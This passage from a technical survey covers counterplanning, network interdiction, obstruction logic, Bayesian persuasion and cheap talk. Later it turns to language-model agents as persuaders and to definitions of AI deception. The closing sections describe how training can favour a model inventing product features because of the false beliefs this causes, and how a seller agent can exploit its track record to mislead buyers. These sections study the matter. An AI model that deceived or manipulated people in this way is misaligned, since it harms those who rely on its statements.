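2. Find the landmarks of each remaining goal. A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every successful plan for that goal.
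3. Keep only the landmarks that all the remaining goals share and that the blocker can make false before the seeker stops needing them.
4. Pick one of these and plan a way to make it false. This plan is the counterplan.

If no landmark passes the third operation, the blocker watches the seeker's next action and starts again.

Suppose the seeker is five steps from each of two exits. Both routes go through the same door at step 3 and split at step 4. The blocker needs two steps to close the door and three to reach either exit. The open door is a landmark for both exits, so the blocker can stop the seeker without knowing which exit it wants. If the blocker sets off at once, it closes the door at step 2 and the seeker can reach neither exit. If it starts one step later, it closes the door at step 3, just as the seeker walks through. If it waits to learn which exit the seeker wants, it finds out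 at step 4, when it has one step left and needs three.

*Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) describes a second use of landmarks, which is to infer an agent's goal. An agent that has just passed a landmark is probably heading for a goal that requires it. The shared door is a good place to block because the seeker has to pass it whichever exit it wants, but for the same reason, seeing the seeker pass it doesn't reveal which exit that is.

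Now suppose the blocker can't get to the door in time, so the two goals no longer share a landmark that it can reach. Each exit is also one step further away for the seeker, which therefore leaves at step 6. The 2018 method has the blocker stand still until the seeker turns at step 4, so it gets to the seeker's exit at step 7, after the seeker has left. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) has the blocker use the waiting time to move toward a "centroid", a position with the lowest average distance to the landmarks of all the remaining goals. Landmarks that several goals share count for more. If the blocker's routes to the two exits share their first two steps, it can wait where they fork, one step from each exit. When the seeker turns at step 4, the blocker gets to the seeker's exit at step 5, before the seeker leaves.

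A blocker that wants a guarantee should minimise its longest distance to any exit rather than its average distance. A blocker standing at one of the exits is 0 steps from that exit and 2 from the other, which gives the same average as standing at the fork. But if the seeker heads for the other exit, this blocker arrives no sooner than the seeker does.

Pozanco and colleagues tested the centroid method on 100 random problems in each of four domains, comparing it with the 2018 method and two simpler ways of using the waiting time. In each problem, the seeker followed an optimal plan for one of three to six possible goals. The table gives the share of problems in which the blocker stopped the seeker.

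| Domain | What the blocker can do | Waits | Moves at random | Heads for a random goal | Heads for the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police control | Close off squares of a city map, tap phone booths | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Painted blocks | Paint blocks so that a robot arm can't use them to build a word | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rovers and martians | Steal a rover's samples, interrupt its messages | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
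| Human resources | Take graduates' interview slots, spoil a rival's university contacts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The centroid method did better than waiting in every domain. The gain was smallest on Mars, probably because the martian can get anywhere on the map with one action, so it loses little by waiting. A gap of 0.1 on 100 problems could also be luck. Pozanco and colleagues conclude that even moving at random is usually better than doing nothing, but their stopping rates support this only weakly, since random movement and waiting did equally well in three of the four domains. Each round of planning took about 40 to 60 seconds on a desktop processor, which is too slow for a real chase.

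The blocker's motive also differs between the domains. The rival company wants to hire the same graduates, so it is competing with the seeker as well as blocking it, while the martian only wants intruders off its planet.

### Interdiction

The seeker in these tests keeps to one plan whatever the blocker does. Interdiction models assume a more flexible opponent, which sees what the blocker has done and takes the best remaining route, but they also assume that the blocker knows where the opponent is going. Economists call this kind of model a Stackelberg game. The blocker is the "leader" because it moves first, and the opponent is the "follower". Pozanco and colleagues count such games among the most successful approaches to stopping an opponent, and one was used for security at Los Angeles International Airport.

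In the basic version, the leader may remove at most $k$ links from a network. If $E$ is the set of links and $c(P)$ is the cost of a route $P$ to the follower's destination, the leader's problem is

$$\max_{R\subseteq E,\ |R|\le k}\ \ \min_{P\subseteq E\setminus R}\ c(P).$$

In the inner part, the follower takes the shortest route that avoids the set $R$, which the leader has already removed. The leader picks $R$ to make that route as long as possible.

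For example, a delivery van can go from a warehouse to a shop through Ashford for a cost of 4, through Ashford and then Barton for 5, or through Carley for 9. If the leader can remove one link, cutting the road from the warehouse to Ashford raises the cost to 9, because it removes both cheaper routes. Cutting the road from Ashford straight to the shop raises it only to 5, because the van can still go through Barton. With two removals, the leader can cut the roads from the warehouse to both Ashford and Carley and stop the van altogether.

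The minimum cut is the smallest number of removals that cuts off a destination. By Menger's theorem, it equals the largest number of routes no two of which share a link, which is two for the van. When the minimum cut is one, every route uses the same link, so crossing that link is a landmark in the sense used above. Finding the best links to remove is much harder in a large network. With 100 links and five removals, the leader has about 75 million sets to choose from.

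The follower may also start moving before the leader has finished blocking. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) analyses a game in which a runner moves along one link at a time and, after each move, a blocker removes one link anywhere in the network. In one of the paper's examples, only two links lead out of the starting point, so removing both would trap a runner that stayed there. But the runner moves first and leaves along one of them, and the blocker then needs at least three removals to cut it off.

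Even so, the blocker almost always wins. As long as no two places have more than one link between them, it can wait until the runner is one step from the goal, remove the link between them, and do the same each time the runner gets that close again. The runner wins only if it starts at the goal or one step away. The blocker in the door example needed foresight only because it had to walk. This one could have waited until the seeker had gone through the shared door and turned toward an exit, and still have stopped it.

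### What a blocker can guarantee

Logicians describe such guarantees in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. The expression $\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle\varphi$ means that the group $C$ has a joint strategy that makes $\varphi$ true whatever everybody outside the group does. Let $g$ stand for "the seeker is at its goal" and $\mathbf{G}$ for "always". Then

$$\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg g$$

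means that $C$ can keep the goal from ever coming true. This is a stronger claim than that the seeker never arrives. A seeker might fail because it took a wrong turn, in which case nobody had the power to stop it.

When the seeker and the blocker take turns and can see everything, one of them always has a winning strategy. To prove this, we collect every position from which the seeker can force its way to the goal. We start with the goal itself and keep adding positions until no more qualify. A position qualifies if it is the seeker's turn and at least one move leads into the collection, or if it is the blocker's turn and every move does. From any position still outside, the seeker has no move that leads in, and the blocker always has a move that stays out, so the blocker can keep the seeker from the goal forever.

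The proof fails when the two sides move at the same time. Suppose two doors both lead to the seeker's goal, and the seeker picks one at the same moment as the blocker locks one. Neither side has a strategy that is certain to win, because each must choose without knowing the other's choice. Each can still secure an even chance by tossing a coin, in line with the minimax theorem. If the seeker can try again after every failure, tossing a coin each time will eventually get it through with probability 1. Standard ATL still doesn't count this as a winning strategy, because the seeker could fail every time.

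*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) uses games of this kind to study how small changes to a system shift power between its agents. In one game, the system moves to a new state only if two agents choose the same action, and neither agent alone can make it move or make it stay. The researchers then change the rules so that the system also stays where it is when both agents choose one particular action. Either agent can now keep it there by choosing that action. Jamming one of the seeker's two doors has the same effect, since the blocker can lock the other.

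However, a blocker can sometimes guarantee success even when both agents move simultaneously. In the simultaneous version of the sabotage game, if the runner and the blocker pick the same link, the runner stays put and the link survives. If only one link leads from the runner's position to the goal, the blocker can pick that link every time and the runner will never cross it. The blocker loses its guarantee in the two-door game because it can't guard both doors in one move.

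An agent can also have a winning strategy without knowing it. In another of Gierasimczuk and Thoft's examples, a runner can see only how many links lead out of its current position. It is next to the goal and would win by taking the only link out. But the previous position also has only one link out, and from there the blocker would win. The two positions look the same to the runner, so it doesn't know that it can win.

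### Options that disappear over time

In game-theoretic terms, blocking removes an action from another player's set, but it can't do so while both players are choosing. Logics of agency turn this into a formal condition called the independence of agents. In STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), a choice is the set of outcomes it leaves possible. Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, state the condition for a version of this logic without time. Take any one of the choices $K_i$ open to each agent $i$, in any combination. Then

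$$K_1\cap K_2\cap\dots\cap K_n\neq\varnothing .$$

At least one outcome is compatible with all the agents' choices together, so no agent's choice can deprive another agent of a choice it has at the same moment.

If the blocker can choose to lock a door, the condition requires the seeker's choice to be "try the door" rather than "go through the door", because no outcome fits both locking the door and going through it. Trying the door is compatible with getting through and with finding it locked. Locking the door makes the attempt fail, but the seeker is still free to make it. The seeker loses an option only at the next step, when it can no longer go through. A model of blocking therefore needs at least two moments, one when the blocker acts and a later one when the seeker has fewer choices. The sabotage game and *Anticipatory Counterplanning* both use the rule that clashing moves cancel out,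 which satisfies the condition by giving every pair of choices an outcome.

*Reasoning About Dynamic Game Models Using Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) describes a game between a "demon" and a "traveller" on a network where disabling each link has a cost. In every round, the demon disables some of the links that lead out of the traveller's position, at a total cost of at most $n$, and must leave at least one open. The traveller then moves along an open link, and the disabled links come back. In obstruction logic, the formula $\langle\dagger_n\rangle\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg g$ means that the demon can keep the traveller from ever reaching its goal $g$ under this limit.

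In one example, a defender responds to an attack on a computer network. The attacker moves among six states, three of which give it full control of a critical server. One of those three also reveals the attacker's identity. The defender can briefly block any step of the attack by reconfiguring the system, but the same step will succeed later unless the defender acts again. With a budget of 5 per round, the defender can keep the attacker from controlling the server until it has identified the attacker. With a budget of 3, the defender can't guarantee this, but it can ensure that an attacker who gains control eventually reveals its identity.

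A computer can check such formulas quickly, in time that grows with the square of the number of states, because blocked links come back and the program only has to track where the traveller is. *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) later added moves with chance outcomes to the logic, and *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) added real-time constraints.

Obstruction logic can't represent closing a route permanently before the traveller gets near it. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) allows this by letting the demon permanently remove links anywhere in the network. In one example, a security engineer trusts a user with a server but not with its administration module. Two links lead to that module, one from the login stage and one from the rest of the server. The engineer can remove both, in an order that depends on where the user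 is. Permanent removal makes checking a formula much harder (the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method is known), because the program has to consider which links are left as well as where the traveller is. A network of only 20 links has over a million possible sets of remaining links.

### Hidden goals, replanning and bystanders

Counterplanning assumes that the seeker's real goal is on the blocker's list. A short list may leave it out, but a longer list can make blocking harder, because each added goal can only reduce the number of landmarks that all the goals share. In the police domain, a patrol that tried to block every way out of the city at once would often have no plan that works. The blocker must therefore wait for the seeker's actions to rule out some goals, and a seeker that disguises its goal can exploit this. Pozanco and colleagues leave such seekers to future work.

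Replanning is less of a problem once the blocker has removed a landmark, because every plan for that goal needed it. The seeker can respond more easily while the blocker is still on its way. The blocker considers only the seeker's optimal plans when judging whether it has time, but a worse plan may use a landmark sooner. In the police domain, the fugitive has to make a call from an untapped phone booth before leaving. It could call from the nearest booth as soon as it sees the police coming, even if that makes the whole journey longer. It could also switch to a goal that the blocker has already ruled out. The method also assumes that a removed landmark can never be restored, whereas many closed doors can be reopened. *On Angels and Demons* does include a player that adds links, called the "angel", which can work with or against the demon.

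Two blockers can easily win the two-door game if each locks a different door. If they can't communicate, they may both lock the same one, just as two agents searching for a camera for the same buyer may visit the same shop. ATL avoids this problem by giving the group a joint strategy, but it doesn't model how the members agree on one. *Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* has several ordinary agents but only one demon that can change the network. Blockers may also disagree about who should do the work, because if locking a door takes a lot of effort, each may leave it to the other.

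Blocking a seeker can also harm other agents, since a locked door stops everyone. The counterplanning method scores a counterplan by the blocker's own steps and doesn't count harm to anyone else. It may even tend to pick places where that harm is large, because a landmark shared by many of the seeker's goals is likely to be somewhere many other agents need to go. When A reserves a camera it doesn't intend to buy, the shop loses a sale and other buyers, as well as B, lose the chance to buy it. If A loses nothing by reserving the camera, it has little reason to hold back, and it could also get something from B just by threatening to reserve it.

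Obstruction logic could include some of this harm in the cost of each link. In the network example, the costs already represent the disruption that reconfiguring causes to the defender's own system. The logic adds up the costs of separate links, but harm to bystanders often doesn't add up that way. If a town has two bridges, closing either one causes a detour, but closing both cuts the town off.

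## Persuasion by choosing what to reveal

A can take away one of B's options by reserving the last camera, or leave B's options alone and change what B knows about them. Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence a decision: changing the incentives (which includes threats of violence), making an action easier, and providing information. Economists call providing information "persuasion", though in ordinary speech the word also covers arguments and framings that reveal no new facts.

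A sender can often benefit from persuasion even when the receiver reasons perfectly, knows that the sender is trying to steer it and never hears anything false.

### A test designed by the seller

Suppose a seller agent offers products to a buyer agent. Both know that 30% of the products are good, but the buyer can't tell which. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and gets 0 if it doesn't buy, so it buys if it thinks the product is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller wants to sell everything.

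Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, model such a situation in four steps:

1. The sender commits to a signalling scheme, which fixes the probability $\varphi(m\mid\omega)$ of sending each message $m$ in each state $\omega$ (here, good or bad). The receiver knows the scheme.
2. Chance picks the state with probabilities $\mu(\omega)$ that both agents know. These probabilities are their shared prior.
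3. The scheme produces a message, which the sender can neither change nor hide.
4. The receiver updates its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for it on average, given the new belief.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each state after a message as

$$\Pr(\omega\mid m)=\frac{\mu(\omega)\,\varphi(m\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu(\omega')\,\varphi(m\mid\omega')}.$$

The scheme could be a test that the seller designs and whose result it must publish. If every product gets the same result, the buyer's belief stays at 30% and it never buys. If the test perfectly separates good products from bad ones, the buyer buys 30% of the time.

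Now suppose the test passes every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones, and a pass counts as a recommendation. The seller then recommends a product with probability $0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7}=0.3+0.3=0.6$. A recommended product is good with probability $0.3/0.6=0.5$, which is just high enough for the buyer to buy it. The buyer therefore buys 60% of the time, twice as often as under full disclosure.

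No other test leads to more sales. Averaged over all messages, the buyer's belief must equal the prior, as it does here: $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit on the beliefs a sender can produce. The buyer purchases only when its belief is at least 0.5, so if it buys with probability $q$, its average belief is at least $0.5q$. That average is 0.3, so $q$ can't exceed 0.6.

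Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example uses the same numbers. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Under the seller's test, half of the buyer's purchases are good and half are bad, so its average payoff is 0. Full disclosure would have given it 0.3. The buyer still has no reason to ignore the recommendations, because ignoring them and never buying would also give it 0.

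### Recommendations worth following

A sender doesn't need elaborate messages for this. Whatever messages it uses, it could replace each one with a recommendation to take the action that the message would have led to, and the outcome would be the same. The receiver follows a recommendation only if doing so is in its own interest, a condition that economists call an obedience constraint. Let $v(\omega,a)$ and $u(\omega,a)$ be the payoffs of the sender and the receiver when the receiver takes action $a$ in state $\omega$. The sender's problem, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Sequential Information Design*, is then

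$$\max_{\varphi}\ \sum_{\omega}\sum_{a}\mu(\omega)\,\varphi(a\mid\omega)\,v(\omega,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,\varphi(a\mid\omega)\,\big[u(\omega,a)-u(\omega,a')\big]\ \ge 0\quad\text{for all } a,a'.$$

The constraint requires that when the sender recommends $a$, no other action $a'$ would be better for the receiver on average. If the seller recommends every good product and a share $x$ of the bad ones, the constraint for "buy" is $0.3-0.7x\ge0$, so $x$ can be at most 3/7. The constraint for "don't buy" holds because the seller gives that advice only about bad products. The problem is linear in the probabilities, so standard software can solve much larger cases.

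Kamenica and Gentzkow found that the buyer can learn less as its interests move closer to the seller's. If the buyer starts to mind bad purchases less and will buy when it sees a 40% chance that a product is good, the seller can recommend 64% of the bad products instead of 43%. If the buyer will buy at 30%, the seller can recommend everything, and the recommendation carries no information.

A buyer may also benefit from being unable to buy much. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) describes a professor, Bob, who praises two of his students equally to Alice and says they are hard to compare. When Alice tells him she can interview only one, he admits that Carol is a bit stronger. Similarly, suppose the buyer has a budget for only 40% of the products, and the seller slightly prefers to sell good ones, perhaps because customers return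 the bad ones. The seller will recommend all the good products and only enough bad ones to use up the budget. The buyer then averages $0.3-0.1=0.2$ instead of 0.

Su and colleagues prove that, with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts the receiver if the sender's interests partly agree with the receiver's in this way and the limit still lets the receiver take the right action every time. The result fails with three states, as they show with an example in which the more constrained receiver does worse.

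### Cheap talk

Without the commitment, the seller sees each product and can say anything about it, with no check or penalty. It gains by recommending bad products too, so it recommends everything. The buyer ignores the recommendations, and sales fall from 60% to zero. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, lists this as a standard case in which no information passes in any equilibrium, because the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. Being free to lie leaves the seller worse off, since even complete honesty would have sold 30%.

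One agent can convey some information to another if their interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender then divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state.

For example, suppose a supplier agent knows next week's demand $\theta$, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a retailer agent decides how much to order. If the retailer orders $a$, its loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the supplier's loss is $(a-\theta-b)^2$. The retailer wants to order exactly what it can sell, and the supplier wants it to order $b$ more than that, where $b$ is the supplier's bias.

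Exact reports can't work. If the retailer believed them, the supplier would add $b$ to each one. If the retailer then subtracted $b$, the supplier would add more. But suppose the supplier can say only "low" or "high", with "low" meaning that demand is below some cutoff $c$. The retailer orders the middle of the interval it hears about, which is $c/2$ after "low" and $(1+c)/2$ after "high". When demand is exactly at the cutoff, the supplier must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal order, $c+b$, must lie halfway between those two orders:

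$$c+b=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{c}{2}+\tfrac{1+c}{2}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=\tfrac12-2b.$$

The cutoff has to be above 0, so a two-message equilibrium exists only if $b<\tfrac14$. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the retailer orders either 0.15 or 0.65. With a bias of 0.2, "low" covers only the bottom tenth of the range.

With more messages, each interval is $4b$ wider than the one below it. Dean (2017), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, derives a condition equivalent to $2bN(N-1)<1$ for an equilibrium with $N$ messages. The table applies this condition to several biases. The error is the root-mean-square gap between the retailer's order and actual demand.

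| Supplier's bias | Most messages possible | Retailer's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |

More conflict means less information because a more biased supplier is tempted to exaggerate further. To remove that temptation, the next higher message must raise the retailer's order by more than the supplier wants. A larger bias therefore requires larger jumps between orders, and fewer of them fit between 0 and 1. Experiments with human players have also found that more conflict leads to less information. The supplier's average loss is the retailer's plus $b^2$, so the supplier would also prefer the retailer to be better informed.

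The seller of good and bad products could say something credible if it had two products to compare. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a buyer can buy at most one of two goods. The values of each good and of buying neither are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the seller truthfully says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because it gains equally from selling either. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference for selling one good, if the buyer doesn't know about it, may determine what the seller says.

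An unreliable channel can also help. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe Roger Myerson's example, in which one player can send another a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states, so its arrival reveals the state, but if it doesn't arrive, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes the sender willing to communicate honestly by pigeon when it would not do so through a reliable messenger. Blume and colleagues prove that with uniformly distributed states and quadratic losses, a small amount of noise can make communication more valuable at almost every level of bias.

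### Persuasion by argument

In all these models, a message is only a label. Dean remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages. An argument, by contrast, has content that the other agent can examine and answer.

The standard computer model of this is the argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. For example, a seller argues that a camera is reliable because it passed a stress test. The buyer replies that the test was done on last year's version, which attacks the seller's argument. The seller answers that both versions have the same parts, which attacks the buyer's. To evaluate the arguments, we accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeat with the arguments that remain. Here we accept the claim about the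 parts, reject the buyer's objection and accept the seller's first argument. If the buyer then shows that the manufacturer changed the shutter this year, we reject the claim about the parts, accept the objection and reject the seller's first argument.

When two arguments attack only each other, this cautious procedure accepts neither. Other versions let an agent accept one of the two, as long as the arguments it accepts don't attack each other and every argument that attacks one of them is attacked in return.

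A dialogue system adds rules about who may speak, which replies are allowed and when the exchange ends. Typically, each agent has a public list of the claims it has made. If the other agent challenges a claim, the first must give a reason for it or withdraw it. Philosophers call this list a "commitment store", although it obliges an agent only to defend what it has said, not to take any later action. In an influential 1995 classification, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguish persuasion dialogues, which start from a conflict of opinion, from negotiations, which start from a conflict of interest. The camera dialogue has elements of both, since the seller argues about reliability to make a sale.

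In these systems, unlike in the signalling models above, the receiver can talk back and can fail to see what follows from its own information. A perfect Bayesian reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows, so a mathematical proof could never change its mind. But a real buyer may have read the dates of the stress test and the shutter change without noticing that one came before the other. Finding such a point can be hard. According to *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Wojtowicz proved in 2024 that discovering a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

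Dung's framework has no payoffs or probabilities. It evaluates only the arguments that someone has put forward, and a seller that knows about the new shutter has no reason to mention it. A buyer that thought about the seller's motives would wonder what the seller was leaving out. Signalling models capture this kind of inference.

### Learning to signal and to listen

The seller's best test depends on knowing the prior exactly, because a recommendation raises the buyer's belief only just enough to make it buy. If only 29% of the products are good, and the buyer knows this but the seller still assumes 30%, a recommendation raises the buyer's belief to only 48.8%, which is too low for it to buy anything. A more cautious seller could plan for 28% and recommend 39% of the bad products instead of 43%. It would then sell 57% of its stock, slightly less than the 58% it could have sold if it had known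 the true share.

Wu and colleagues build this caution into a learning algorithm. In their Markov persuasion process, the sender meets a new receiver at every step, and each receiver's action affects the situation the next one faces. For example, a ride-hailing platform uses hints about demand to send freelance drivers across a city. The sender doesn't initially know the prior, its own payoffs or the effects of the receivers' actions. The algorithm is pessimistic about the prior, so its recommendations remain worth following, and optimistic about options it has rarely tried, so it explores them.

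Wu and colleagues prove that the sender's total shortfall over $T$ episodes, compared with the best possible scheme, grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the average shortfall per episode falls to about a tenth. They assume that each receiver cares only about its immediate payoff, because earlier work had shown that even approximating the best scheme is NP-hard when the receiver plans ahead. This assumption is a big restriction for drivers who work the same streets every day.

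In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) let both sides learn by trial and error, which creates another problem. The sender's first messages are nearly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them. The sender's messages then have no effect, so it has nothing to learn from. The two are stuck in a babbling equilibrium, which exists in every cheap-talk game. Recommending a single action makes this more likely, because the receiver can only follow the recommendation or ignore it, and a sender still learning will sometimes recommend badly. In an earlier experiment that Lin and colleagues discuss, listeners learned to pay attention to a speaker only when this benefited them, much as an obedience constraint would predict.

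To avoid the trap, Lin and colleagues let the sender use more messages than there are actions, and loosen the obedience constraints to suit agents that are still experimenting. They also change how the sender learns. Leaving aside what the receiver observes for itself, the sender adjusts its scheme in the direction

$$\nabla V\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,W(\omega,a)\,\big(\nabla\log\varphi(m\mid\omega)+\nabla\log\pi(a\mid m)\big)\Big],$$

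where $V$ is the sender's expected payoff, $W(\omega,a)$ is the value to the sender of the receiver's action $a$ in state $\omega$, and $\pi(a\mid m)$ is the receiver's probability of taking that action after message $m$. An ordinary learning rule would treat the message like any other action and keep only the first of the two gradient terms. The second accounts for how the receiver's response changes with the scheme. Lin and colleagues report that the method worked on two small tasks with mixed motives, Recommendation Letter and Reaching Goals. In the first, a professor knows whether a student is strong or weak and an employer decides whether to hire.

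The receiver may also have to work out the scheme for itself. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver that counts how often each signal has occurred with each state. In each round, it sees a signal, acts on its counts so far and then learns the true state.

This makes the seller's 3/7 test less effective. Half of the recommended products are good in the long run, but in any finite record the share will be above half about as often as below it. A buyer that has seen 11 recommended products has a 50% chance of having counted fewer than six good ones, in which case it refuses to buy. This lowers expected sales from 60% to 30%. If the seller recommends only 1/7 of the bad products, three quarters of its recommendations are good and the same buyer refuses only about 3% of the time. Expected sales are then about 39%,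 so the seller sells more with the more honest test.

Probine and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. After $k$ rounds, the sender's loss compared with a receiver that knows the scheme is at most

$$\sum_{s}\sqrt{\frac{p(s)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu_s}{d_s},$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of signal $s$, $\nu_s$ measures how uncertain the state remains after that signal, and $d_s$ is the distance between the receiver's belief and the nearest belief at which it would change its action. For a recommendation under the 3/7 test, $d_s$ is zero and the bound promises nothing. The bound also tends to grow with the number of signals, because the receiver sees each one less often.

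They then designed schemes for such receivers, either by optimising the sender's payoff directly with stochastic gradient descent or by assuming that the receiver makes random mistakes. Both methods did significantly better than the scheme that would work best on a fully informed receiver, and gradient descent did best when there were few rounds to learn from. In an example about public safety alerts, the gradient descent scheme used fewer signals and made the citizens' best responses to them easier to tell apart, which required revealing more than the planner would otherwise have wanted.

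### Language models as senders and receivers

In Li and colleagues' version of the problem, the professor and the employer are both language models. The state is a written description of the student, and the signal is the text of the letter, as in a real recommendation, rather than one of two options. The payoffs are still numbers. The researchers search for good prompts using PSRO, the method that grows a population of strategies, and leave the models' weights unchanged. A strategy here is an instruction to the model, such as how much detail to give about the student's background. They also express the sender's commitment and the obedience constraints in words.

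They tested the method on recommendation letters, courtroom exchanges and law enforcement. They report that it reproduced the known solutions to the classic problems and found effective strategies when the agents used free text or interacted over several stages. This is evidence that a game solver can find persuasive prompts when the persuasion model's assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence about what language models do when nobody optimises their prompts or enforces a commitment.

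Experiments on language models in debates and elections come closer to that, but they measure different things. The competition scores in Ma and colleagues' debates rated what the speakers wrote, not whether it persuaded anyone. El and Zou's simulated voters stated a preference between two campaign statements. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Breum and colleagues in which language models changed the opinions of other models playing assigned characters. That study also measured what the models said, and a buyer may agree with a whole pitch without buying.

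*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) recorded agents' votes separately from what they said. In each run, two candidate agents and 16 voter agents could post, reply and like on a simulated social network modelled on Twitter. The voters ran on eight models and the candidates on three. Each agent had randomly generated political views and personality traits, and the two candidates had to have nearly opposite profiles. Another agent invented news events, including scandals about the leading candidate. Voters could vote or abstain at the end of each simulated day and were told to choose a candidate at the end of the run.

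Six of the 11 runs kept the same voters and rotated three models through the two candidate roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four and Claude 3.5 Haiku won none. A second group of six runs, which shared one run with the first, pitted Gemini against GPT each time and varied the agents' backgrounds. Each model won two elections, and two were ties. Bao suggests that Gemini's superior abilities contributed to its success, but grants that it could be chance. Chance, or something particular to the first group's voters, seems the better explanation, because Gemini and GPT did equally well in the second group.

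A separate language model labelled the messages using a list of 25 persuasion techniques. It applied 125,254 labels to about 43,000 posts and replies, roughly three per message, and the most common was an appeal to credibility. These counts don't measure whether a message changed what another agent did. Bao points out that most messages received at least one label, so the models with more labels were mainly those that had posted more.

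It is unclear why voters' assigned views had little or no relation to their choice of candidate. The campaign may have overridden those views, or the models may just as well have ignored them from the start and followed some habit from training. Comparing the results with elections in which voters read the candidates' profiles but no messages would help separate the two explanations. Voting is also a weaker kind of action than buying with a budget, because the voter lost nothing whichever candidate won.

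These agents also fit the assumptions of Bayesian persuasion poorly. A shared prior is doubtful when the models come from different developers and have learned from different data. In *ElecTwit*, the news agent could choose whether its stories were true or false, so the voters had no common estimate of their reliability. Such differences matter a great deal when a sender's recommendation leaves the buyer only just willing to buy. Under the 3/7 test, a buyer that thinks 20% of the products are good, not 30%, will rate a recommended product only 37% likely to be good and won't buy it.

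Exact updating is also doubtful. Bao's agents became obsessed with "ink" and demanded written proof, though all anyone on the platform could offer was another short post. A perfect Bayesian would respond to an emotional appeal only as far as it revealed something about the state. To test this with the product example, an experimenter could tell a language-model buyer the pass rates, then raise the share of bad products that pass from 40% to 50%. An exact updater would stop buying, since the chance that a recommended product is good falls from 52% to 46%. The experimenter could then keep the pass rates fixed and reword the recommendation. An exact updater wouldn't react, so any change in purchases would be the effect of framing.

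Wolitzky remarks that the assumption of commitment is often inappropriate. Software makes commitment easier in one way, since a seller agent could publish its code or let a third party run the test. But it also makes commitment harder, because a language-model agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which its owner can rewrite between sales without the buyer noticing. Li and colleagues suggest that in a long interaction, the two sides learn each other's strategies, which has much the same effect as commitment. This works only while past behaviour predicts future behaviour. If a seller has been reliable for a hundred sales and plans to leave the market, it can recommend all its remaining bad products, and a buyer that relies on the seller's record will buy them.

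## Deception and false beliefs

A seller with a published test can profit even when the buyer knows exactly how the test works, but a seller that recommends its last bad products before leaving the market profits only if the buyer holds a false belief. Most people would call the departing seller deceptive, but whether the first seller is deceptive depends on how deception is defined.

### Effect, intention and purpose

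Under the broadest definition, an agent deceives another whenever it causes the other to believe something false. This definition is easy to apply to software because it doesn't require knowing what the deceiver wants or believes, but it also counts honest mistakes as deception.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a narrower definition from philosophy, in which an agent deceives by intentionally causing a false belief that it does not hold itself. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which studies bidding agents, also requires a purpose. It defines deception as behaviour that intentionally misleads others to increase the chance of winning. Lying for fun would therefore meet only the philosophical definition.

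Deception can also be defined by purpose instead of intention. If inventing features helps to sell a product, training like El and Zou's will favour doing so because of the false beliefs it causes, whether or not the model represents what customers believe.

### Reading intention off behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of intention based on an agent's choices. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. The damage to the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed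 anyway. When an agent has several reasons and no single one is enough, the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the other action as good.

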